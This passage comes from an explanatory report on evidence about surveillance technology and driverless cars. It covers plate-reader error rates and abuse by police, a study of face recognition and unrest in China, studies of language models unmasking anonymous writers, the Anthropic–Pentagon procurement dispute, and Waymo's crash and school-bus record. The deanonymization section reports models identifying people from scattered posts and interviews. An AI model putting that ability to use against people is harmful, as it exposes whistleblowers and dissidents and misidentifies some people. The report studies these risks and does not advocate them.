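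Independent evidence on misreads is scarce. The Office of Justice Programs' *License Plate Recognition (LPR) Systems* describes field tests that the US Justice Department funded from 2006, but nobody seems to have published a recent independent error rate for either network. If the UK's cameras misread even 1 percent of plates, they would create about 900,000 wrong records a day. Most would do no harm, because the misread number wouldn't be on any police list. But if one in 10,000 matched a wanted vehicle, officers would receive 90 false alerts a day. An alert can also be false when the camera reads the plate correctly, for example if police haven't removed a recovered car from the stolen-vehicle list.

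Supporters argue that plate readers make the public safer. The Home Office's *National ANPR standards* describes them as a source of leads and evidence against travelling criminals, organised crime and terrorism. This is plausible because criminals often use cars and witnesses rarely remember a full plate number. It is harder to find out how many crimes police would not have solved without the readers.

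Flock Safety claims that police use its products to solve 700,000 crimes a year, or 10 percent of all reported crime in the United States. The company based this estimate on a 2023 survey of its customers and FBI crime figures. Satisfied customers may be more likely to answer such a survey, and detectives might have solved many of these cases without the plate records.

The best independent test, *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019), found a much smaller effect. It studied nearly 100 readers that police in Charlotte, North Carolina, had installed at fixed locations, and compared how often and how quickly detectives closed cases before and after. Detectives closed more car theft and robbery cases afterwards, especially in places with many readers, but the improvement was not statistically significant once the researchers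 controlled for other factors. In *LPR Deployment in the Field*, CEBCP, the research centre where both researchers work, calls this "tentative evidence" of modest gains.

The evidence for narrower benefits is better. According to Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief*, studies have shown that the readers help police make more arrests and recover more stolen vehicles. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* notes that results on preventing crime are mixed and depend on how many readers police have and how they use them. Most of this research covers networks much smaller than Flock's. A network that covers thousands of towns might help more with offenders who travel between them, but a study of one city can't measure that.

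### Searches with no police purpose

The first objection to plate readers is that a list of journeys reveals a good deal about a car's owner, such as weekly visits to a clinic, a mosque or a union office. Nearly everyone in the database is innocent. *Police use of automatic number plate recognition* (2016), a post on an official UK government blog, called the readers an effective tool but warned of their "potential to intrude hugely on individuals' privacy". The UK network now collects about three times as many readings as it did then.

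Some police officers have abused this access. One officer used his department's Flock account to make more than 700 unauthorised searches for his estranged wife's car between September 2024 and June 2026, or slightly more than one a day, as Fortune (2026) reported after his arrest. More accurate cameras would make this kind of abuse more harmful, because the stalker would lose track of his victim less often.

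The same article reports that officers can search for a vehicle across thousands of jurisdictions at once by describing it in ordinary language, such as by its colour or a bumper sticker. They do not need a warrant, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Opposition has come from both parties, and in July a Republican congressman from Texas proposed new restrictions on federal agencies.

Flock announced changes in August 2026 in response to documented abuses. Among other things, cities can now block outside searches related to immigration, according to an earlier report by Fortune (2026). Some cities also publish search totals. Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* points residents to a public website that shows how often its police use the system. These totals would probably not expose an officer who was stalking someone, since one extra search a day looks like normal police work.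 Someone would have to notice and question the officer's repeated searches for the same car.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

The officer misused a tool that his department had bought for other purposes. A government may also buy surveillance software to control the people it watches. The most thorough study of whether this works is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examined face recognition and political unrest in China.

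The researchers collected 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news articles. These included protests, demands such as those for material aid or a change of policy, and threats such as boycotts. They also searched almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified 28,023 that police and other public security bodies had signed with face recognition companies. They then compared purchases and unrest in each prefecture, a unit of local government, each quarter.

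Local authorities bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else could explain both increases. Fast-growing cities, for example, could have both more protests and more money for software. A second estimate therefore used only the unrest that could be predicted from the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people gather on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, but it gives officials no other obvious reason to buy face recognition. The effect of this unrest was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

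It is harder to show that the software then reduces unrest. Places with the most unrest buy the most software, so a simple comparison could make it look as if face recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether the same weather leads to less unrest in places that have already bought more of it. Leaving out the controls, they estimated

$$U_{it} = \beta_1 A_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 W_{it} + \beta_3 W_{it} A_{i,t-1}$$

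where $U_{it}$ is unrest in prefecture $i$ in quarter $t$, $W_{it}$ measures how favourable the weather is to unrest, and $A_{i,t-1}$ is the amount of face recognition that local security bodies had bought by the previous quarter. If the software suppresses unrest, $\beta_3$ should be negative. In the basic version, $\beta_2$ was 0.92 and $\beta_3$ was −0.23, so a prefecture with one standard deviation more face recognition than average had a response to the weather about a quarter weaker.

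| What the prefecture had bought more of (by one standard deviation) | Change in the effect of weather that favours unrest |
|---|---|
| Face recognition for police and security bodies | −25% |
| Face recognition and high-resolution cameras together, for the same bodies | About −60% |
| High-resolution cameras alone | No effective reduction |
| Face recognition for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | −5%, not statistically significant |

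If well-run or technologically advanced places simply had less unrest, face recognition in hospitals should have shown a similar effect, but in the last row it did not. The row on cameras alone fits the idea that coverage depends on software, because footage is of little use when nobody has time to watch it. Police forces that bought face recognition also hired fewer new officers a year later, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

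The evidence still has weaknesses. Nobody assigned the software to prefectures at random, so those that bought more may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The main result is significant only at the 10 percent level in its basic version, though it reaches the usual 5 percent level with a full set of controls. The contracts also don't show how officials used what they bought.

A more serious worry is that the unrest data come from news reports, and the Chinese state controls the country's media. If officials who bought face recognition also became better at keeping protests out of the news, unrest would seem to fall even if it didn't. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, that their data closely match counts from Radio Free Asia, and that the results are similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event. These are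 good reasons to think censorship doesn't explain the whole effect, but it could still explain part of it.

If the result is right, face recognition helped the officials who bought it limit protest, and residents with a grievance about aid or local policy lost one way of pressing it. Others may have gained from safer streets, but the study didn't measure crime. The companies also benefited. Within two years of a first security contract signed after unrest, a company was producing about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, many of them for commercial customers. Such contracts also tripled the likelihood that a company would begin to export. The researchers claim that the software strengthens the state's control and that the state's demand for control helps the industry, but not that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

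### Putting names to anonymous writing

Cameras record where people go, but surveillance can also use what people write. Large language models, the software behind chatbots, can connect details scattered across many posts with public information about a named person. A patient investigator can do this too, but rarely has time for more than a few targets.

Studies of this ability report precision, the share of the names a model gives that are correct, and recall, the share of all the people in the test whom it names correctly. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their real names. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, a model with internet access correctly named 226 of the users and wrongly named 25, a recall of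 67 percent and a precision of 90 percent. In a separate test that matched forum accounts to professional profiles, recall at 99 percent precision was 45.1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for an older method without language models.

These users had never tried very hard to hide, so recall would probably be lower for people who had. Three studies tried to identify people from real interviews that Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude, had published with identifying details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published research. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists, with two wrong names. Both groups had chosen interviews that discussed the scientist's past work and had to judge for themselves whether a match was right.

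*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 of these interviews, including those with people in other occupations, and found 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. To test models where the right answers were known, Wen and Li also created 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages. The best models named 47 to 48 percent of these people. For answers labelled highly confident, six of the systems were right 89 to 97 percent of the time. The gap between 3.4 and 48 percent suggests that the risk depends heavily on how much a person has already made public.

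Ordinary anonymisation gave limited protection. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of artificial interviews that models had identified. At least one model still identified 85.3 percent of the interviews.

Lermen and colleagues think models mostly use the same clues as a skilled investigator and have made the search cheaper, at $1 to $4 per profile in their main test. If so, the machine's advantage is again coverage. The harm from mistakes grows as coverage does. At 90 percent precision, one in ten identifications names the wrong person, and a government looking for the author of a critical blog might not check carefully.

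Police could use the same ability to find people who post threats or blackmail children, which would be a real benefit. But whistleblowers and dissidents may stop writing if they expect the state to identify them. There is little evidence for this chilling effect on speech. The closest is the Chinese study, which Beraja summarised by saying that face recognition "is effective in chilling unrest", as Democracy Digest reported. But the study measured unrest, not the posts people decided against writing, and its results may not apply to countries with independent courts.

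### What governments are known to do with language models

Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use language models to unmask journalists and activists. There seems to be no public evidence that a government has done this on a large scale. Official use is known only more generally. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that American national security agencies were using Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

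Court records describe Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence, according to *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative news site PJ Media. This suggests that officials have used a language model on intercepted communications, but it doesn't show how many messages they gave it or whether any came from Americans.

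Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted companies to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", as Common Dreams reported. On March 3 Hegseth excluded Anthropic's products from the Defense Department's supply chain under two separate laws, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

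In August a federal judge in California found the exclusion unlawful under one of the laws, which requires a hostile motive. But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld it by two votes to one under the other law, which the majority said does not require one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to do something the department needed, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Other parts of the federal government may still use Claude.

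Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

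The ruling was about whether the department may refuse a supplier that restricts its product. It didn't decide whether the government may use language models for mass domestic surveillance, and the dispute is not evidence that the government has done so. But the dispute does show how much depends on the word "lawful". Police can already search billions of records of Americans' car journeys without a warrant, so a promise to stay within the law may still allow a great deal of surveillance.

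## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Researchers can compare driverless taxis fairly with human drivers because both do the same job on the same streets, and police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades. No such comparison is possible for a social media feed or a network of number-plate readers. But the taxis drive only in certain places, and companies and police count crashes by different rules, so researchers spend most of their effort estimating how many crashes people would have had over the same miles. Almost all the evidence concerns Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, because other American operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars travel without a driver.

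### The record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, with no human driver in the car. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crashes over that distance with those it would expect from average human drivers in the same parts of Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt.

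| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% |

The page gives rates and reductions, which can be used to calculate the expected and actual numbers of crashes. It reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected for human drivers, a reduction of 94.82 percent. Human drivers would therefore have had $55 / 0.9482 \approx 58$ such crashes, and Waymo had 3. The city figures give the same total, with two in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none elsewhere.

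Three is a small number, and with different luck it could easily have been one or six. Statisticians usually describe counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of $k$ crashes is $e^{-\mu}\mu^k/k!$ when the long-run average is $\mu$. The highest average that is still reasonably compatible with Waymo's record is the one at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

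$$e^{-\mu}\left(1+\mu+\frac{\mu^2}{2}+\frac{\mu^3}{6}\right)=0.025$$

The solution is a highest average of 8.77 crashes. The same calculation for three or more crashes gives a lowest average of 0.62. Dividing both by the 58 expected crashes puts Waymo's rate between 1 and 15 percent of the benchmark, a reduction of 85 to 99 percent. The 183 crashes with any injury give a narrower range for the reduction, 79 to 85 percent.

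These ranges account for chance but not for errors in the data. Waymo identifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown when it hasn't obtained the report, so the count of three could rise. If the count doubled, the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

Waymo's results have been steady. The company reported 92 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent fewer at 220 million. These percentages are consistent with a count of serious-injury crashes that stayed at about three while the miles grew. The reduction in all injury crashes was 82 percent both times.

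Almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided would have happened at intersections. Human drivers would have had about 404 crashes with other vehicles there, and Waymo had 15. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with a human benchmark of 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), found a similar pattern over 56.7 million miles. None of the 11 crash types it examined was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

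### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The raw number of crash reports exaggerates how often driverless cars crash. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Until June 2025, the rule covered almost any physical contact. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Few people would report such a bump. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, which both companies and police record more reliably. The June 2025 rule change, described in Waymo's release notes (Waymo, 2025), mainly affected minor crashes, since companies must still report every alleged injury and airbag deployment.

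Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven. They count the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in a crash after 100. A driverless car that hits another car after 100 miles has done no worse than these drivers, but it would seem twice as dangerous if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Police in the United States recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, or 1.9 per million miles, but these involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 per million miles.

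NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the human crash rate from police reports by 0.68. This correction is uncertain because the true share of unreported crashes varies from city to city. Without it, human drivers would be expected to have had about 696 injury crashes over Waymo's miles instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers in those comparisons.

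The benchmark also depends on where the cars drive. Waymo divides each city into small areas and gives each one a weight equal to its share of Waymo's miles:

$$B=\sum_c \frac{m_c}{M}\,r_c$$

Here $r_c$ is the human crash rate in area $c$, $m_c$ is the distance Waymo drove there and $M$ is its total distance. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 1 in the suburbs. They do a fifth of their driving in the centre, so their citywide average is 2. If Waymo does four-fifths of its driving in the centre, its benchmark is 5. A Waymo rate of 1 would be 80 percent below that benchmark, but 50 percent below the citywide average.

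Weighting by place is reasonable, since people who drive downtown also crash more there, but it raises the benchmark considerably in some cities. The original release, in September 2024, used citywide rates instead (Waymo, 2025). The method also can't adjust for the time of day, because official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo does a larger share of its driving then than human drivers do, the benchmark is too low.

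Finally, the comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles so far. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. If a Waymo or a human driver made a cyclist swerve into a parked van, the figures would not include the cyclist's injury in either case.

### An independent count of police-reportable crashes

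The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, tried a different way of making the crash records of self-driving cars and human drivers comparable. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all operators. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736 with usable descriptions.

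The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, or 22 percent. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Allowing for chance, the reduction is between 60 and 75 percent.

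| Area | All crashes: Waymo | All crashes: people | Difference | Injury crashes: Waymo | Injury crashes: people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 0.25 | 1.33 | −81% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 0.39 | 1.73 | −77% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | 0 | 1.42 | −100% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

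All rates are per million miles. The Austin result means little, because it rests on two crashes in roughly 560,000 miles.

Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, so the researchers checked their answers against signs of actual police involvement. They found such signs in 68 percent of the crashes they had marked as reportable, 42 percent of the maybes and 16 percent of those marked as not reportable. They concluded that they had probably overcounted. But they had marked many more crashes as not reportable than as reportable, so 16 percent of that group is still a lot of crashes. If the same shares held for Waymo's driverless crashes, police would have been involved in about 83 of them, not 64, and the reduction would be about 59 percent. However, police may be more likely to come when a car has no driver.

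IIHS relies on Waymo for mileage data, though not for its benchmark, and Waymo's data page quotes IIHS's chief research officer praising the company's openness. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is more cautious than Waymo's publicity. IIHS president David Harkey says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that current federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

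### The two results for San Francisco

In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS find that Waymo's cars have 35 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, while Waymo claims 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Much of the gap arises because the IIHS figure covers crashes of every severity. For injury crashes alone, IIHS estimates 76 percent fewer.

The human record of minor crashes in San Francisco is probably incomplete. Of the human crashes that police recorded there, 53 percent injured someone, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix. Drivers in the two areas have injury crashes at nearly the same rate, so the difference is probably due to fewer of San Francisco's minor crashes reaching police records, rather than its drivers having fewer of them. Arizona's reporting threshold is lower, at $300 of damage instead of $1,000, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Los Angeles has the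 same threshold as San Francisco and a much higher recorded rate. If the human rate for minor crashes is too low, Waymo will look worse than it should. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of crashes without a known injury appears slightly higher than the human rate, at about 1.25 per million miles compared with 1.13.

The rest of the gap, from 76 to 90 percent, comes largely from the benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. The correction for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 is probably due to location, because IIHS averages over the whole urban area around San Francisco, while Waymo gives more weight to the crowded streets where its cars spend most of their time.

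Neither benchmark suits every purpose, but Waymo has a lower injury crash rate even in the combination least favorable to it. Waymo's own count, which includes any alleged injury, comes to 0.67 injury crashes per million miles overall. The IIHS rate for human drivers is 1.49, with no correction for unreported injuries and no weighting by place. Waymo's rate is 55 percent lower in this comparison, which is mismatched and also covers different years. Waymo's adjustments therefore affect the size of its advantage but don't account for all of it.

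### Insurance claims and newer cars

Neither comparison accounts for who caused a crash. Liability claims come closer to doing so, because people file them to get a driver's insurer to pay for damage or injury. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with those against human drivers in the same places. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury.

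Waymo had 88 percent fewer property claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Its fleet is modern, while ordinary traffic includes many old cars without automatic braking, so the study also compared Waymo only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Against those cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent (Waymo, 2024). Newer cars had fewer claims than the average car, but that difference explains very little of Waymo's lead.

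The 90 percent reduction is imprecise because it is based on only two injury claims. It implies that about 20 claims were expected. By the Poisson calculation, two claims are compatible with a long-run average of up to 7.2, so the true reduction could be as low as 64 percent. Waymo describes the study as robust evidence that it was not responsible for the vast majority of its collisions. The low number of claims supports this, but an insurer's payment doesn't establish who drove badly, and some claims take years to appear.

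In a paper on pricing insurance for driverless cars, Jang also calculates how much weight an insurer should give each city's own record. The weights range from 0.12 to 0.46, where 1 means relying on that record alone. An insurer should therefore still rely more on the average of all the cities than on a city's own record, and a city Waymo has just entered has no record yet.

### Waymo as the source of the data

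Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more independent evaluations because so much of the data comes from Waymo. The company files the crash reports, measures the miles and employs many of the researchers. Hiding injury crashes would be risky, since federal law requires Waymo to report them and the other people involved can go to the police or a lawyer. Mileage would be easier to inflate, because the law doesn't require Waymo to publish it. But the advantage in the IIHS study would disappear only if Waymo's cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

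The companies' written crash descriptions are weaker evidence. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to decide from the company's description of each crash whether the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle or been hit by it. Separately recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of these that way. This suggests that companies' descriptions play down their vehicles' part in crashes. It casts some doubt on the IIHS finding that automated vehicles were the likely main contributor to only 14 percent of police-reportable crashes, because the researchers judged this from the same kind of text. Waymo's figures on injuries and airbags are less likely to have this problem because they come from recorded fields and police reports.

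### Empty cars and crashes from behind

A Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger has no occupants who could be injured. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Of those, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of crashes with somebody on board.

Jang estimated that, for all operators combined, empty vehicles explain about 42 percent of the gap in injury rates between human-driven and driverless crashes. Among fairly serious crashes, 66 percent of those involving human drivers injured someone, compared with 28 percent of driverless ones, a gap of about 38 percentage points. When Jang counted only driverless vehicles with passengers, the driverless share rose to 44 percent and the gap shrank to about 22 points.

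That figure concerns how often a crash injures someone once it has happened, so it doesn't mean that empty seats account for 42 percent of Waymo's advantage per mile. As a rough adjustment, if all of Waymo's crashes had injured people as often as the crashes with passengers in Jang's study did, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would be 72 percent instead of 82. Airbag crashes provide a further check, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo's reduction in those crashes is also 82 percent. Empty seats can't explain the lower number of injured pedestrians either.

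Whether to adjust for the absence of a driver is also debatable. A taxi driver who isn't in the car can't be injured, which is a real benefit. Teoh and colleagues point out that this benefit could shrink or disappear if robotaxis put more traffic on the road.

Some people also suspect that driverless cars brake so abruptly that other drivers run into them, and that blaming those drivers hides the problem. Rear-end crashes do make up 48 percent of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Jang found that automated vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal, since every such crash has one driver in front and one behind.

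A low ratio could mean that the cars rarely hit others or that others hit them unusually often, so the rates per mile are more informative. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers and was hit from behind 40 percent less often. The second result is based on 13 crashes and falls just short of statistical significance. It provides no evidence that Waymo's braking causes more rear-end crashes than ordinary driving does, though a smoother driver might have avoided some of the 13.

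In the IIHS study, crashes with cyclists were the only type more frequent for Waymo, at 1.19 times the human rate. There were only three such crashes, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.7 times. In Waymo's much larger record, 9 cyclists were injured, compared with 65 expected at the human rate, so Waymo is unlikely to be worse than human drivers at avoiding cyclists.

### Comparison with a sober, attentive driver

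The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for deciding whether a city's streets are safer with Waymo than with the traffic it replaces. It doesn't show whether Waymo drives better than a careful person, which a sober, attentive driver might want to know before choosing to ride instead of drive.

Nobody can directly calculate a crash rate for careful drivers. Police may note that a driver in a crash was drunk, but no one records how many miles people drive sober. A rough test is to assume that impaired and inattentive driving causes half of all human crashes, and to remove those crashes from the benchmark. This lowers the benchmark too far, because the miles those drivers covered are still counted. The expected number of serious-injury crashes would fall from 58 to 29, still almost ten times Waymo's 3. For crashes with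 any injury, the expected number would fall from 1,024 to 512, and Waymo would have 64 percent fewer than expected instead of 82 percent fewer.

Waymo has also simulated a careful driver with a model called NIEON. The simulated driver is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict", meaning they are already watching the danger as it develops. They start to brake or swerve after a human reaction time. This is a demanding standard because no real person drives like this all the time.

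Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. When it replaced the driver who had started the crash, the software avoided every crash, mostly by not speeding or running red lights. When it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, it avoided 82 percent. In a comparison published in 2022, the researchers tested the software and NIEON, a model of an unimpaired human driver who is always attentive, in the same emergencies. The software avoided 75 percent of the crashes and NIEON avoided 62.5 percent.

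That lead is much smaller than the one in the crash statistics, which suggests that a good part of Waymo's advantage on the road comes from never being drunk or distracted rather than from faster reactions. But the study covered few crashes, Waymo built both of the systems being compared, and a simulated driver may not behave as a real one would. Chandler was also one of the places where Waymo had tested its cars most.

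### Mild weather and slow streets

The cities in Waymo's record get almost no snow. This doesn't bias the comparison, because the human drivers in the benchmark had the same mild weather, but it means the results don't extend to snowy conditions. In the IIHS comparison, 3 percent of Waymo's crashes and 5 percent of human drivers' crashes happened on wet roads, so rain seems to make little difference, though Waymo's figure represents only two crashes.

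Road speed may matter more. In the IIHS study, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Some of this difference is due to missing data, since police recorded no speed limit for 24 percent of the human crashes. Still, Waymo's cars probably spent more of their time on slow streets, where collisions do less harm. Waymo's weighting by area corrects for some of this, but streets in the same area can have very different traffic. If Waymo's cars tend to take the quieter streets, the benchmark is somewhat too high. No published data show how often they do.

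### Why no claim about deaths is yet possible

Deaths are so rare that even a very safe fleet needs an enormous distance to prove itself. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a single death to show that they are less deadly than people. Human drivers in the United States were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If $f$ is the probability of a death in any one mile, the probability of no deaths in $n$ miles is

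$$(1-f)^n \approx e^{-fn}$$

For 95 percent confidence, this probability must be no more than 5 percent at the human rate. The required distance is therefore

$$n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{f}=\frac{3.00}{1.09\times 10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

Waymo has driven almost exactly that far, 271.3 million miles, but the calculation applies only to a fleet with no deaths. The federal reports contain no fatal crash of a driverless Waymo through 2024. News reports describe at least two since. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several vehicles stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died in Tempe, near Phoenix, after running into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian and then being hit by a second car, which drove off.

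Neither account suggests that the Waymo was at fault. Both crashes still count, because the human record also includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own. Waymo counts deaths as serious injuries, so both crashes should be among the three in that category. There can't have been more than three fatal crashes by June 2026 unless some police reports are still missing.

The IIHS data provide a closer human benchmark than the national average. They contain 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. An equally dangerous fleet would have two or fewer by chance about 6 percent of the time, and three or fewer about 15 percent. The record suggests fewer deaths but isn't statistically significant by the usual standard, and Waymo says it hasn't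 driven far enough for a significant result.

With two fatal crashes, the same standard would require about 286 million miles, which Waymo would reach in a few weeks at its current pace of roughly 4 million miles a week. A third fatal crash would raise the distance to about 352 million. Meeting this standard would show that the cars are less deadly than human drivers, but not by how much. Estimating a death rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate and more for a safer fleet.

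## Where driverless cars do worse than people

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but in 2025 and 2026 they also drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. Both can be true, because a crash rate gives little weight to situations that are rare or that seldom end in a crash. If a car meets situation $s$ on average $n_s$ times per million miles, mishandles it with probability $f_s$, and the mistake injures somebody with probability $h_s$, its rate of injury crashes is

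$$R=\sum_s n_s f_s h_s$$

The following example uses invented numbers, all per million miles except the percentages.

| Situation | Times met | Mistakes: people | Mistakes: driverless car | Share of mistakes that injure somebody | Injury crashes: people | Injury crashes: driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary junction | 500,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Closed lane | 20 | 0.02 | 2 | 2% | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

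The driverless car has 88 percent fewer injury crashes overall than a person, but it is 100 times as likely to drive into a closed lane. A regulator who looked only at crashes would notice this problem late, perhaps after a car had hit a road worker, so regulators also investigate violations that hurt nobody.

### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around such a bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation that October. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

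Waymo explained why its cars had driven past stopped school buses in a filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars are designed to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that was widely deployed by mid-September changed how they predict what other vehicles will do. After that, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. In the first known case, on September 22, the car slowed to 5 miles per hour, then continued while the stop arm was still out. The software had detected the bus and begun to yield, but it then applied a sensible rule about not blocking buses in a situation where the law requires cars to stay stopped.

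Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and sent a correction to every affected car between November 5 and 17. Waymo formally recalled the 3,067 vehicles on December 10, after it had fixed them. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

But the violations continued. The Austin school district said Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by December 1, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo had attributed only 12 citations to the fault, so at least eight of Austin's must have had another cause. Atlanta's schools knew of six violations. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

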